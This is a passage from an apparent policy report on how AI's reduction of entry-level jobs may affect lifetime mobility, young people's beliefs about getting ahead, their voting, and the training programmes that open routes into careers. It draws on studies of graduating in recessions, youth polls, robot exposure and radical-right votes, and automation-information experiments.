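Fewer entry-level jobs do not necessarily reduce mobility over a lifetime. Someone who starts a career two years late and then catches up loses income but ends up in much the same position. None of the AI studies follows people long enough to show whether they catch up, so the best guide is what happened to people who graduated in earlier recessions. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, quoted in Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*, says the current job market is "clearly feeling like a recession" for young graduates,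 although the economy is not in one.

The standard study is *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012), which followed Canadian men who left college between 1976 and 1995. Those who graduated in a typical recession at first earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If it shrank steadily, it would total a little under half a year's pay. Kahn (2010) found larger and longer losses among white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, whose wages were still lower 15 years later.

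The unlucky Canadian graduates started at employers that paid less and caught up by moving to better ones. Those with the best prospects moved quickly, while those with the weakest could suffer permanent losses. If the people who recover fastest are those who already had the most advantages, a bad start can reduce relative mobility as well as income.

If AI is the cause, the losses could last longer. After a recession, employers start hiring juniors again, and people who missed out can apply. If AI has permanently taken over the tasks that juniors used to learn on, those openings won't return. If the supermarket graduate tries again in three years, she will have no relevant experience and will be competing with more recently trained graduates. Later classes may face the same market, so there may be no recovery to help her reach the level that people a few years older did.

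Firms that stopped training junior workers would run short of senior ones, which might eventually persuade some firms to train people again. AI could also open other routes into skilled work. In experiments, AI tools have often helped the least experienced workers most, so people may be able to do jobs that once required years of practice. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most often to IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. But they were too few to raise average pay among chatbot users, and all of them already had a job before they switched.

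Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI assistant that helps programmers write code, hired more entry-level software engineers. A junior who uses Copilot can produce more in her first year. In the invented example, if AI raised the value of the junior's work from $70,000 to $90,000 a year instead of halving it, the firm would make $10,000 a year from her while she was still learning. It could then afford to train her even if a rival hired her away as soon as she became a senior.

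## How early career setbacks change beliefs about getting ahead

The graduate working at a supermarket knows that several hundred employers turned her down, but she has to guess why. A rejection email reads the same whether the firm has given the work to an AI system, stopped hiring because of interest rates or found somebody with better marks. Even economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about the cause.

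A shortage of first jobs could change beliefs in three ways. People whose own search fails learn firsthand that they cannot get in, but they are a fairly small group, mostly new graduates and school leavers. Their friends, siblings and parents learn by watching them, which is Hirschman's tunnel effect in reverse. News and conversation about AI reach everyone else, including pupils who have never applied for a job and older workers whose careers are safe.

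Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reports a survey by the polling firm Generation Lab in which 3% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI. Another 24% knew someone who had. If a person knows the work histories of nine others, and each has a 3% chance of having lost a job to AI, the chance that at least one of them has is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%. Eight times as many people can therefore know someone who lost a job this way as have lost one themselves. In practice, friends often do similar work, so some people will know several who lost jobs and many will know none.

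### Recessions between the ages of 18 and 25

The best evidence on how a bad start to a career changes beliefs comes from recessions. In *Growing Up in a Recession* (2009, later revised), Giuliano and Spilimbergo asked whether people who lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 hold different views afterwards. Psychologists call this period the impressionable years because political attitudes seem to change more easily then than later in life.

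Giuliano and Spilimbergo's main data come from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans repeatedly between 1972 and 2010 and recorded the region where each person lived at 16. They counted a recession as a year in which the region's real income per head fell by more than 3.4%, the cutoff for the worst tenth of regional growth figures since 1929. They then compared people who had grown up in different regions, allowing for age and year of interview. For example, someone born in 1938 lived through a recession by this measure if they grew up in New England, but not if they grew up on the Pacific coast.

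The table shows how much people who experienced a recession in those years differed from people who did not. The last column shows how much people who were unemployed when interviewed differed from everyone else.

| Outcome | Recession at 18 to 25 | Unemployed now |
|---|---|---|
| Government should help the poor (1 to 5) | +0.033 | +0.118 |
| Luck matters more than hard work (1 to 3) | +0.017 | +0.058 |
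| Liberal political views (1 to 7) | +0.133 | +0.100 |
| Voted for the Democratic presidential candidate | +4.3 points | +5.0 points |

The effect on beliefs about luck is tiny, equivalent to fewer than two people in a hundred moving from saying that luck and hard work matter equally to saying that luck matters most. The difference in votes is much larger, which is odd if beliefs about luck produce the votes. The Great Depression may partly explain this gap. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote was greatest in the 1970s and 1980s, when many voters were people who had been young in the 1930s, and some of them may have stayed loyal to Franklin Roosevelt's party.

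But party loyalty of that kind cannot explain everything. In a survey of 37 countries, Giuliano and Spilimbergo found a similar shift to the left among people who were young when national output fell by at least a tenth. These people also tended to feel less control over their lives and to blame poverty on injustice.

Two checks make it less likely that the American results reflect some other difference between regions. When the researchers replaced each person's recession history with that of a randomly chosen neighbouring region, the effects were no longer significant. Recessions in youth also did not predict views on homosexuality, which is the expected result if they change only economic and political beliefs. Recessions before age 17 or after 25 had little effect on most outcomes, although those between 26 and 33 seemed to matter somewhat for political behaviour. The political effects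 faded as people aged, but the effects on views about redistribution mostly lasted.

In a long-running study of Americans who finished high school in 1972, high unemployment in their state when they were between 18 and 25 made them more likely to say that luck matters more than effort, but high unemployment when they were 32 did not. The estimate controls for people's own unemployment and earnings, so the effect was probably not limited to those who lost jobs. Others may have drawn the same lesson from friends or the local news.

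The effect was slightly weaker among those who had finished college, had good school grades or earned more. Recessions usually hurt graduates less than other workers, but that protection helps little if the missing jobs are graduate jobs, so graduates' weaker reaction may not hold in a shortage of junior jobs.

Living through a recession had an average effect of 0.028 standard deviations on preferences for redistribution across three questions. That is only about twice the negligible effect of the short animations about social mobility that Alesina and colleagues used, even though a recession may seem a far stronger treatment. One reason may be that most people who come of age in a recession still find work. If only a tenth of all those who come of age in a recession changed their views, the average would mean a change of 0.28 standard deviations among that tenth, but nobody has shown that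 the effect is so concentrated.

A recession affects most occupations at once, while AI may be reducing first jobs in only some. If junior programming jobs disappear, nursing is still open, so people may conclude that they chose the wrong subject rather than that effort goes unrewarded. But if the loss lasted, it would affect people born across many more years than a recession does.

NBER's *Growing up in a Recession*, a summary of the 2009 version, adds that people who grew up in recessions had less confidence in public institutions. So a bad start could make people want more help from a government they trust less.

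### What young Americans expect

The Harvard Youth Poll asks Americans aged 18 to 29 whether they will be better or worse off financially at their parents' age than their parents are now. The April 2026 figures in the table come from the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), and the others from Peck and Talev.

| Poll | Better off | Worse off | Difference |
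|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 39% | 17% | +22 |
| April 2026 | 28% | 25% | +3 |
| October 2026 | 25% | 27% | −2 |

The latest poll is the first in which pessimists outnumbered optimists. Their lead is within the margin of error, but the fall in optimism since 2021 is far outside it. Among college students, the share who expect to do better has fallen from 74% in 2003 to 28% now. Even so, most young Americans do not expect to be worse off than their parents. In April, 26% expected to be about the same and 17% were not sure.

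The Harvard question compares finances, but other survey questions relate more closely to first jobs. In the April poll, 70% of students at four-year colleges thought their classmates would find it difficult to get a permanent job, though only 342 students answered. In May 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 10,091 adults of all ages to compare young people's chances with those of their parents' generation. The share who said finding a job is harder now rose from 39% in 2021 to 64%, while the share who said it is easier fell from 40% to 15%.

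Many young people expect AI to make matters worse. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 44% thought AI would take opportunities away from them and 14% thought it would create more. In *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*, Cross (2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. This was the steepest rise of any age group, and adults under 30 are now as likely to expect job losses as people aged 30 to 64.

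These beliefs do not closely follow people's own exposure to AI. In the 2025 Harvard poll, 49% of college graduates expected to lose opportunities, compared with 42% of people who had no degree and were not studying for one. Graduates' jobs are much more exposed, so the gap should be wider if people judged mainly from their own job searches. Most of the pessimism more likely comes from public talk about AI, which both groups hear.

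### Why belief can run ahead of experience

In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Dixon (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey asking 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% had taken a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion or other advancement that they thought was related to AI.

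Dixon's survey included no unemployed people, however, so it misses anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another. It also misses people who never got a first job in their field, such as the supermarket graduate, who would truthfully answer no because she has a job and has never lost one. *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (NationofChange, 2026) reports that 41% of unemployed respondents in an Ipsos survey said AI had already harmed their field. Their belief about the field does not show that AI was the reason they were out of work.

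People who have lost a job may not know the reason either. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* describes a Gallup survey in which only 1% of laid-off workers gave a reason related to AI or automation, while 15% mentioned restructuring or downsizing. Some of that restructuring may have involved AI, and some young people who tell pollsters that AI replaced them may have lost their jobs because their firm was short of money.

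Expected job losses are far higher than reported ones. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, find that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. That is about 10% a year, compared with reported losses of less than 1% a year in Dixon's survey. The average may overstate what a typical worker believes, since people who have no idea often answer 50%. A Gallup question that avoids this problem gives a similar number but suggests milder expectations. LatestLY reports that 18% of workers thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025.

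Few people lost jobs in the past three years, but AI systems have improved quickly, and workers may be right to fear more disruption in the next two. Employers, however, have overestimated how soon AI would reduce staff numbers. In *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, McKinsey reports that 32% of those it surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce staff numbers at their organisations, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. For the following year, 39% expected one. As Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested, such forecasts may be enough to stop firms hiring juniors.

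### Prices, homes and the state of the country

AI is only one reason for the pessimism, and perhaps not the main one. In the April Harvard poll, 1% of respondents named jobs or unemployment as the national issue that concerned them most, 7% named inflation and 10% named the economy in general. Half said rising prices put them at personal risk "a lot", and 41% said the same of housing costs. In October, 79% called the cost of living a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to Peck and Talev.

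Housing can make people feel blocked even when their careers are going well. More than half of the young adults in the Generation Lab poll said owning a home was a top goal, but only about half thought they would own one within ten years, and 28% thought it very unlikely. A junior accountant who gets every promotion she hoped for may still see house prices rise faster than her salary, and more entry-level jobs would not make her feel less blocked.

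Political mood probably contributes too. In October only 9% of young Americans thought the country was heading in the right direction, the lowest in the poll's history, and many worried about war and corruption. Someone who dislikes the government may describe their own prospects more pessimistically. Each poll samples different people, so the results cannot show whether those who became pessimistic had failed to find work, could not afford a home or were angry about politics.

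### The "permanent underclass"

The bleakest version of the belief that AI blocks mobility is that class positions will soon become permanently fixed. According to an essay republished by CuencaHighLife, Americans began to use "underclass" widely in the 1960s to describe factory workers whom automation had left behind. By the 1980s the word had a harsher meaning. According to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026), writers of that decade used it for poor people who lived on benefits although they were able to work, and associated it with crime and drug abuse.

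The current version of the "permanent underclass" prediction spread as an online meme in the technology industry. Badham's hostile newspaper column, *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'*, traces it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects AI to match or exceed human abilities by 2027. According to the prediction, people have little time left to build wealth, because once AI and robots can do all work, nobody will be able to rise by working. Those who own capital would stay rich and everyone else would depend on welfare. Even some people who find this exaggerated say it is partly true.

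An example with invented numbers shows what the argument assumes. Suppose that nobody earns wages, capital returns 10% a year and every household spends $20,000 a year. A household with $200,000 has returns that exactly cover its spending. One that starts with $300,000 has about $414,000 after eight years, while one that starts with $100,000 runs out of money during the eighth year. Households above $200,000 would therefore get richer and those below it poorer, so a few years' extra saving now could decide which class a family ended up in.

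If the government gave every household $20,000 a year, and we ignore the taxes that would pay for it, both fortunes would grow by 10% a year, so the richer household would always have three times as much as the poorer one. Positions would be frozen, as the meme describes, but without the destitution. A household with no capital would receive its $20,000 each year but would never build any capital unless it saved some of that money. The claims that positions will freeze and that most people will be poor are therefore separate, and public policy could make one true and the other false.

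Critics dispute the argument for opposite reasons. Of Dollars and Data's *There Will Be No Permanent Underclass* doubts that labour will lose its value and appeals to Jevons' paradox, in which using something more efficiently leads people to use more of it. If AI cut the cost of a program by 90% and customers then bought twenty times as many, total spending on software would double. It quotes a technical lead at the internet company Cloudflare who expects more developers as a result. But higher spending creates jobs only if people do part of the extra work. If AI can write the additional programs too, the spending helps AI companies but doesn't improve graduates' prospects.

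In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti accepts that AI could replace all workers but thinks it foolish to expect owning capital to provide an escape. Borretti argues that shareholders and billionaires would also lose power to machines, leaving no secure upper class to join. Trammell's forecast, by contrast, depends on owners keeping their property rights.

The meme is odd as a political belief because it implies that effort helps people get ahead, but only until a deadline. Somebody who can get a job at an AI company has good reason to work harder and to oppose taxes on the wealth they hope to build, while somebody who cannot may decide it is already too late. The meme could therefore divide young people by how close they are to the industry, though this is conjecture. The Harvard and Pew questions cover jobs and parents' finances, and do not measure how many people think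 class positions will freeze.

### Whom people blame

Two people who are equally sure they are stuck can want different things from politics because they blame different causes. The table lists some plausible links between the causes people blame and what they want from politics, with the evidence for each from this section and earlier ones.

| Blamed for the setback | Possible political response | Evidence |
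|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Trying harder, or withdrawing from politics | Mostly conjecture; in Piketty's model, families differ in how much they think effort pays |
| Bad luck | More support for redistribution | Both are more common after a recession in youth, but the data do not show that one causes the other |
| Employers | Support for unions or tighter regulation | Conjecture |
| AI companies | Support for limits on AI or taxes on its owners | Conjecture |
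| Immigrants | Votes for the radical right | A strong association with votes, but inconsistent evidence that setbacks cause the hostility |
| The government | Voting out those in office, or distrust of public programmes | Leaders lose office more often when unemployment is high, which is also only a correlation |

People tend not to blame themselves for their own setbacks, which fits Weber's experiment, but onlookers may be quicker to blame them, as Hirschman expected. Parents and children could then disagree about who is to blame for the same failed job search. According to Fortune (2026), about eight in ten Americans under 35 called the economy poor in April, compared with six in ten aged 55 and over. The Harvard pollster John Della Volpe says young people are often frustrated that their parents do not understand how much easier they had it at the same stage of life.

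In the 2025 Harvard poll, more young Americans saw AI as a threat to their job prospects (59%) than saw companies moving jobs abroad (48%) or immigration (31%) as one. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans saw AI as a threat. These answers describe fears about the future, and respondents could name all three threats, so they don't show what people would blame after an actual rejection.

If AI replaced immigration as the usual explanation for lost opportunity, radical right parties might lose one of their strongest arguments. They might also add AI companies to the elites they campaign against, as left-wing populists could. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Generation Lab, suggests AI is easy to blame because it is "one faceless thing", but that may also make it hard to vote against. Large corporations are a more definite target, and 68% of young Americans in the October Harvard poll said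 corporate power was a serious threat to their financial security.

People who blame the government do not necessarily know whom to support instead. In the Generation Lab poll, 36% of respondents chose neither party when asked which they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, a larger share than either party received. Half of young Americans agree that people like them have no say in what the government does, 15 points more than in 2017 (Selker, 2026, *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction*). Some may look for a candidate from outside the established parties, and others may not vote. The share of young Americans who said they would definitely vote in the midterm elections fell from 40% in 2022 to a third in October 2026, and most of the drop was among Republicans, whose party held the presidency.

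## How voters and parties respond to automation and AI

Manufacturers began installing large numbers of industrial robots in the mid-1990s, so researchers can trace the political effects through two decades of elections. Although robots replaced manual workers and AI mostly affects office work, robots also closed a way into secure jobs. In Germany, they left fewer manufacturing jobs for people entering the labour market, though other industries added enough jobs to offset the losses.

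### Industrial robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, studied 14 Western European countries from the early 1990s to 2016. They found that exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties at both the regional and individual levels.

Anelli and colleagues calculated each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread. Comparing regions by how many robots they have would be misleading, because firms buy more robots when business is good, and perhaps also where unions are strong, and either could affect votes. If a country's car makers add 10 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, a region where 20% of workers made cars has an exposure of 2 robots per 1,000 workers, and a region where 2% did has an exposure of 0.2.

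They then predicted each industry's robot purchases in one country from the same industry's purchases in the other countries. This removes most of the effect of local events, since a strike in Turin, for example, has little influence on Swedish car makers. It does not remove the effect of shocks that hit the same industry everywhere, such as a worldwide fall in demand for cars.

Measuring an individual's exposure is harder, because a person's current job may itself be a result of automation. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now clean a fast-food restaurant, and a measure based on that job would miss the loss. It would also miss anyone who never got into the factory. Anelli and colleagues used labour surveys from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs people of a given age, sex, education and region would have held before most of the robots arrived:

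exposure = growth in the country's robots × sum over all jobs of (chance of holding the job × how easily machines can do it)

For example, a man without a degree in an industrial region might have had a 40% chance of a job that scores 0.9 for ease of automation and a 60% chance of one that scores 0.4. His vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.60. A woman with a degree in the capital might have had a 5% chance of a job that scores 0.9 and a 95% chance of one that scores 0.2, so her vulnerability is 0.24. If the country's stock of robots grew by 10%, his exposure would be 0.060 and hers 0.024.

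Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* reports that more exposed people were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, a large increase relative to the low baseline of 4.8%.

However, the growth in robots is the same for everyone who votes in the same national election, so the estimate compares people who differ in age, sex, education and region. Less-educated men in industrial regions may have had other reasons for turning to the radical right. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), reports that the result held after controls for hostility to immigrants, threats to status, traditional values and globalisation. This makes those other reasons a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

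Workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution, but exposure to robots did not increase votes for left-wing parties and may have reduced votes for the mainstream left. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of compensation had lost credibility because governments were short of money and the main parties' economic policies had become similar. Automation also weakened the unions that had connected factory workers to left-wing parties. The radical right offered a vaguer promise to protect workers and restore a familiar way of life. People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

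### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, measured exposure in American local labour markets in much the same way. They compared the growth in robots between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from Mitt Romney in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016. The table shows how many percentage points Trump gained for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, across 3,108 counties.

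| Method | Gain for Trump | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2.0 | ±1.0 |
| Controls for population, jobs, industry and trade | 1.2 | ±0.4 |
| Same controls, comparing counties within states | 0.5 | ±0.5 |
| As above, with exposure predicted from industries in 1980 | 1.3 | ±0.7 |
| As above, also using European instead of US robot growth | 6.8 | ±11.6 |

The last estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Frey and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.3. At that rate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure would have moved towards Trump by about 0.9 points more than one at the 25th. The average county moved by 5.9 points, so most of the swing had other causes.

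Even so, they calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so moving half a point of the vote to Clinton would have reversed all three results. Many other small influences could equally be said to have decided the election. The calculation also assumes that robots affected votes only where they were installed. Voters everywhere may have reacted to news of factory closures, so a comparison of counties can't show how the country would have voted without new robots.

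Both studies support the view that technological change can change how people vote, but neither measured tolerance of inequality. People who voted for Trump or the European radical right may have wanted their old economy back without minding that others were rich.

### What people want after hearing about automation

Experiments can isolate the effect of giving people information about automation, but the results look contradictory. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that such information increased demand for redistribution, while Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that it did not.

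Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. A random half then saw their own estimate next to the average estimate that workers in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. Seeing a figure 50 to 100 percentage points above their own raised the average income tax rate people favoured by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) they would choose.

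Few workers can have received news that bad, because the average gap between the two figures was only about 2 points. Bad news also made people more likely to say they would join a union and less likely to say they would vote. It did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupations.

In Ladreit's study, 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its staff. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others read no reason for the layoffs. Mentioning machines changed support for retraining and financial help by 0.002 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on support for taxing and regulating firms or for limiting trade and immigration.

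The comparison partly explains the null result, because both groups had read about people losing their jobs, and about three-quarters of those who were given no reason for the losses already supported retraining and financial help. The experiment therefore shows that people do not think being replaced by a machine makes workers more deserving of help, not that people are indifferent to job losses.

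Ladreit also found that the article made people more pessimistic about American jobs but not about their own. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found a similar gap in a survey of 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. The correlation between the two fears was below 0.1, so expecting higher unemployment barely predicted whether someone feared for their own job.

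Golin and Rauh's participants may have reacted because they were given a figure for their own occupation. But in an earlier experiment that Ladreit describes, Zhang told Americans their own chances of losing their job to automation, and this changed their view of the threat to American jobs without changing their views on redistribution, trade or immigration.

People's responses to information about automation also depend on their prior beliefs. Arntz and colleagues told some participants about research in which robots had not reduced total employment. On average, this reduced worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. People who were already optimistic about technology then wanted less government help, while people with neutral views wanted slightly more. Pessimists did not change their demands, although their worry about unemployment fell the most. Telling participants that robots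 reduce the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers had little effect, probably because almost 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

Ladreit suggests that people also don't push back because they see automation as fair. Among people who read that machines would replace the workers, the share who said firms are justified in automating was 4 percentage points higher, up from 36%. Someone who thinks a firm behaved reasonably has less reason to want the government to step in.

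But perceived fairness may not be the main obstacle, because people can come to see automation as fairer and still want the same help for workers. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants read only about the costs of a firm's decision to automate, and others also read about the benefits. A general description of the benefits raised the perceived fairness of the decision by 0.45 points from a base of 3.23, and precise figures for prices and jobs raised it by 0.14. Neither changed support for any of eight policies, which ranged from basic income to taxes on robots.

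Experiments suggest that people who confront the technology directly may prefer to slow it down. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which workers watched videos of AI performing the task they did most often. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego and others, information about technological risks likewise increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers.

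### Using AI at work

For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023 and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions on a difficult text. About half were encouraged to use ChatGPT, so that they could find out for themselves what AI could do, and the rest were told not to use it.

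People who used it felt no more at risk of losing their jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI would benefit them and that its products did more good than harm, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat or want the government to limit it. Yet they gave more support to government training programmes and placed themselves further to the left. Their support for guaranteed jobs and help for the unemployed also rose, but these increases were of borderline statistical significance.

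This does not fit well with the usual theory that people want a safety net because they fear they will need it. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about less skilled workers, though the study did not test this explanation directly. The shift to the left may partly reflect the order of the questions, since people who have just endorsed several government programmes may describe themselves as more left-wing to be consistent. Men accounted for all the increase in support for training.

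Among graduates, support for training was the only policy view that clearly changed. This suggests that graduates with jobs may favour help for people who fall behind without wanting more income redistribution. But the participants were early users of ChatGPT, when it needed close supervision. A worker who now watches an AI agent complete a whole project may be less confident about staying ahead of it.

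### What voters want and what parties offer

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024. In the group that had not read any political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The researchers see an unmet demand, because parties said little about either technology in their programmes or on social media.

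The demand is broad but may not be very strong. About 43% of the full sample said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did so when given a link at the end of the survey. More than half of those signatures went to a petition to both promote the technology and protect workers, and another 36% went to one only to protect workers.

The experiment also suggests that parties have been cautious because the issue does little to mobilise their supporters against their opponents. Some participants read a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read an optimistic or balanced statement became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also narrowed differences of opinion,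 as optimists reacted more to the pessimistic statement and pessimists to the optimistic one.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work became more common but still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. When speakers proposed a response, they mentioned investment and wider use of AI in 55% of cases, regulation or restriction in 22%, training in 21% and compensation for workers in only 2%.

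| Party family | Usual view of what AI means for work | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic | Opportunity | Investment and wider use |
| Radical right | Opportunity | Investment and wider use |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Leans towards investment and wider use |
| Green | Leans towards threat | Evenly split between wider use and regulation |
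| Radical left | Threat | Regulation and restriction |

The figure for compensation probably understates what parties offer. It would not count a minister who defends unemployment benefit without mentioning AI, though the benefit would also help people who lose their jobs to AI. After allowing for party family, governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and opposition parties as a threat, so some parties that now criticise AI may describe it more positively once in government.

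The radical right has not campaigned on AI's threat to workers, which is surprising given that robot-exposed workers' votes shifted toward it. Many of its supporters have insecure jobs, but Chueri and Törnberg point out that its talk of national strength also fits a race to adopt AI. Support for restraining AI comes mostly from the radical left and, less consistently, from the greens.

In the United States, too, the clearest calls for restraint have come from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years. A few months later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres.

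### Whether graduates will vote as factory workers did

Measures based on current jobs miss the graduate working in a supermarket, just as they miss the young people who never got into the factory. Studies that rank voters by current occupation may therefore find that people in exposed jobs are content, because those shut out of these jobs are counted elsewhere.

Graduates may also value work for much the same reasons as factory workers. Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from the AI company Google DeepMind. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. A third mainly valued the work itself, 23% the company of others and 17% the status. These proportions were similar for office and manual workers.

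Jacobs found that, among workers who expected AI to damage their industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" increased most in those who valued their job for reasons other than money. If that belief helped the radical right win support among displaced factory workers, it could do the same among graduates. But these results are correlations, and people who distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

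There are stronger reasons to expect disappointed graduates to turn to the radical left. In Germany, people from high-status families whose careers fell short of what they might have expected leaned towards the radical left rather than the radical right. The radical left also already proposes restraints on AI, which would suit graduates who want them, whereas the radical right mostly wants more AI.

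They are also more likely to know what has happened to them, whereas displaced factory workers may have blamed imports or immigrants for jobs lost to robots. Ladreit found that people who said they had lost a job to a robot or to foreign competition were more favourable to limits on trade and immigration, but only when they read an article about layoffs that gave no reason for them. When the article gave automation as the reason, the difference disappeared. Young Americans already name AI as a threat to their prospects more often than they name immigration. But knowing the cause may not stop people from turning against immigrants. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues cite, participants choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

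AI will also divide graduates more sharply than robots divided assembly workers. An experienced programmer may earn more by using the same system that keeps a beginner from being hired. Anelli and colleagues describe research by Gallego and others which found that educated British workers in industries that used computers heavily became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. If established professionals respond to AI in the same way, those in highly exposed occupations could move to the right on economic policy while young people outside those occupations move to the left.

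The effect on elections also depends on where people live. Robots were concentrated in manufacturing regions, including some in states that decided the 2016 election. If the graduates who cannot find office jobs live mainly in large cities that already vote for the left, their votes will change fewer results. Golin and Rauh's findings on bad news suggest that many may not vote at all.

Blocked graduates therefore seem more likely to move to the radical left or stop voting than to turn to the radical right, as many voters in the factory regions did. That forecast depends on parties keeping their present positions. Politicians still rarely give speeches about AI and work, so a radical-right party could begin to campaign against AI companies without reversing many past promises.

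## Policies that open routes into careers

A policy meant to help people advance should be judged separately on whether it improves their actual prospects, whether it changes what they believe about those prospects, and whether it changes how they behave politically. A training scheme might get the supermarket graduate a programming job and still leave her convinced that people like her rarely get one. Another might restore her hope for a year without leading to a better job. Most evaluations look only at actual prospects, usually by measuring earnings.

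### Training for a particular industry

The strongest evidence concerns sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry where employers are hiring. Staff ask those employers which skills they need, teach those skills, and help participants with applications and with problems such as childcare. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised trials covering eight providers and 6,465 people. In each trial, staff screened applicants, and the suitable ones were then randomly offered or refused a place. The researchers compared everyone offered a place with everyone refused one, because counting only those who finished the course could have exaggerated its benefits.

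The table covers the three trials that followed people for at least five years. The figures for Project QUEST's cost and latest gain come from the evidence summary *Project QUEST* (2024), and the other figures come from Katz and colleagues.

| Programme | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2 to 32 weeks, in IT, health care, manufacturing and other fields | 14% | 12% after six years | $4,500 to $7,500 |
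| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mainly in IT and business | 39% | 34% in year 5 | $23,100 |
| Project QUEST | About two years at a community college, in health care | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15 to 20% in years 9 to 14 | $14,400 |

The fourth trial, of three established providers, found a gain of 29% in the second year. These are large effects. Katz and colleagues note that several other American programmes for young people raised earnings by less than 10% after three or four years.

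The gains came mostly from better jobs. WorkAdvance and Year Up made people more likely to be employed at first, but that effect faded within a few years, while the gain in earnings lasted. Year Up tripled the share of young people who were working and earning at least $15 an hour, from 15% to 46%. One WorkAdvance provider, St. Nick's Alliance, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. Many went into that work, but their earnings barely rose because the industry paid about the same as the jobs they would otherwise have had.

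Per Scholas, the WorkAdvance provider that taught IT, increased earnings by a total of about $28,700 over five years, more than six times its net cost. Year Up's benefits over the same period were 1.66 times its cost.

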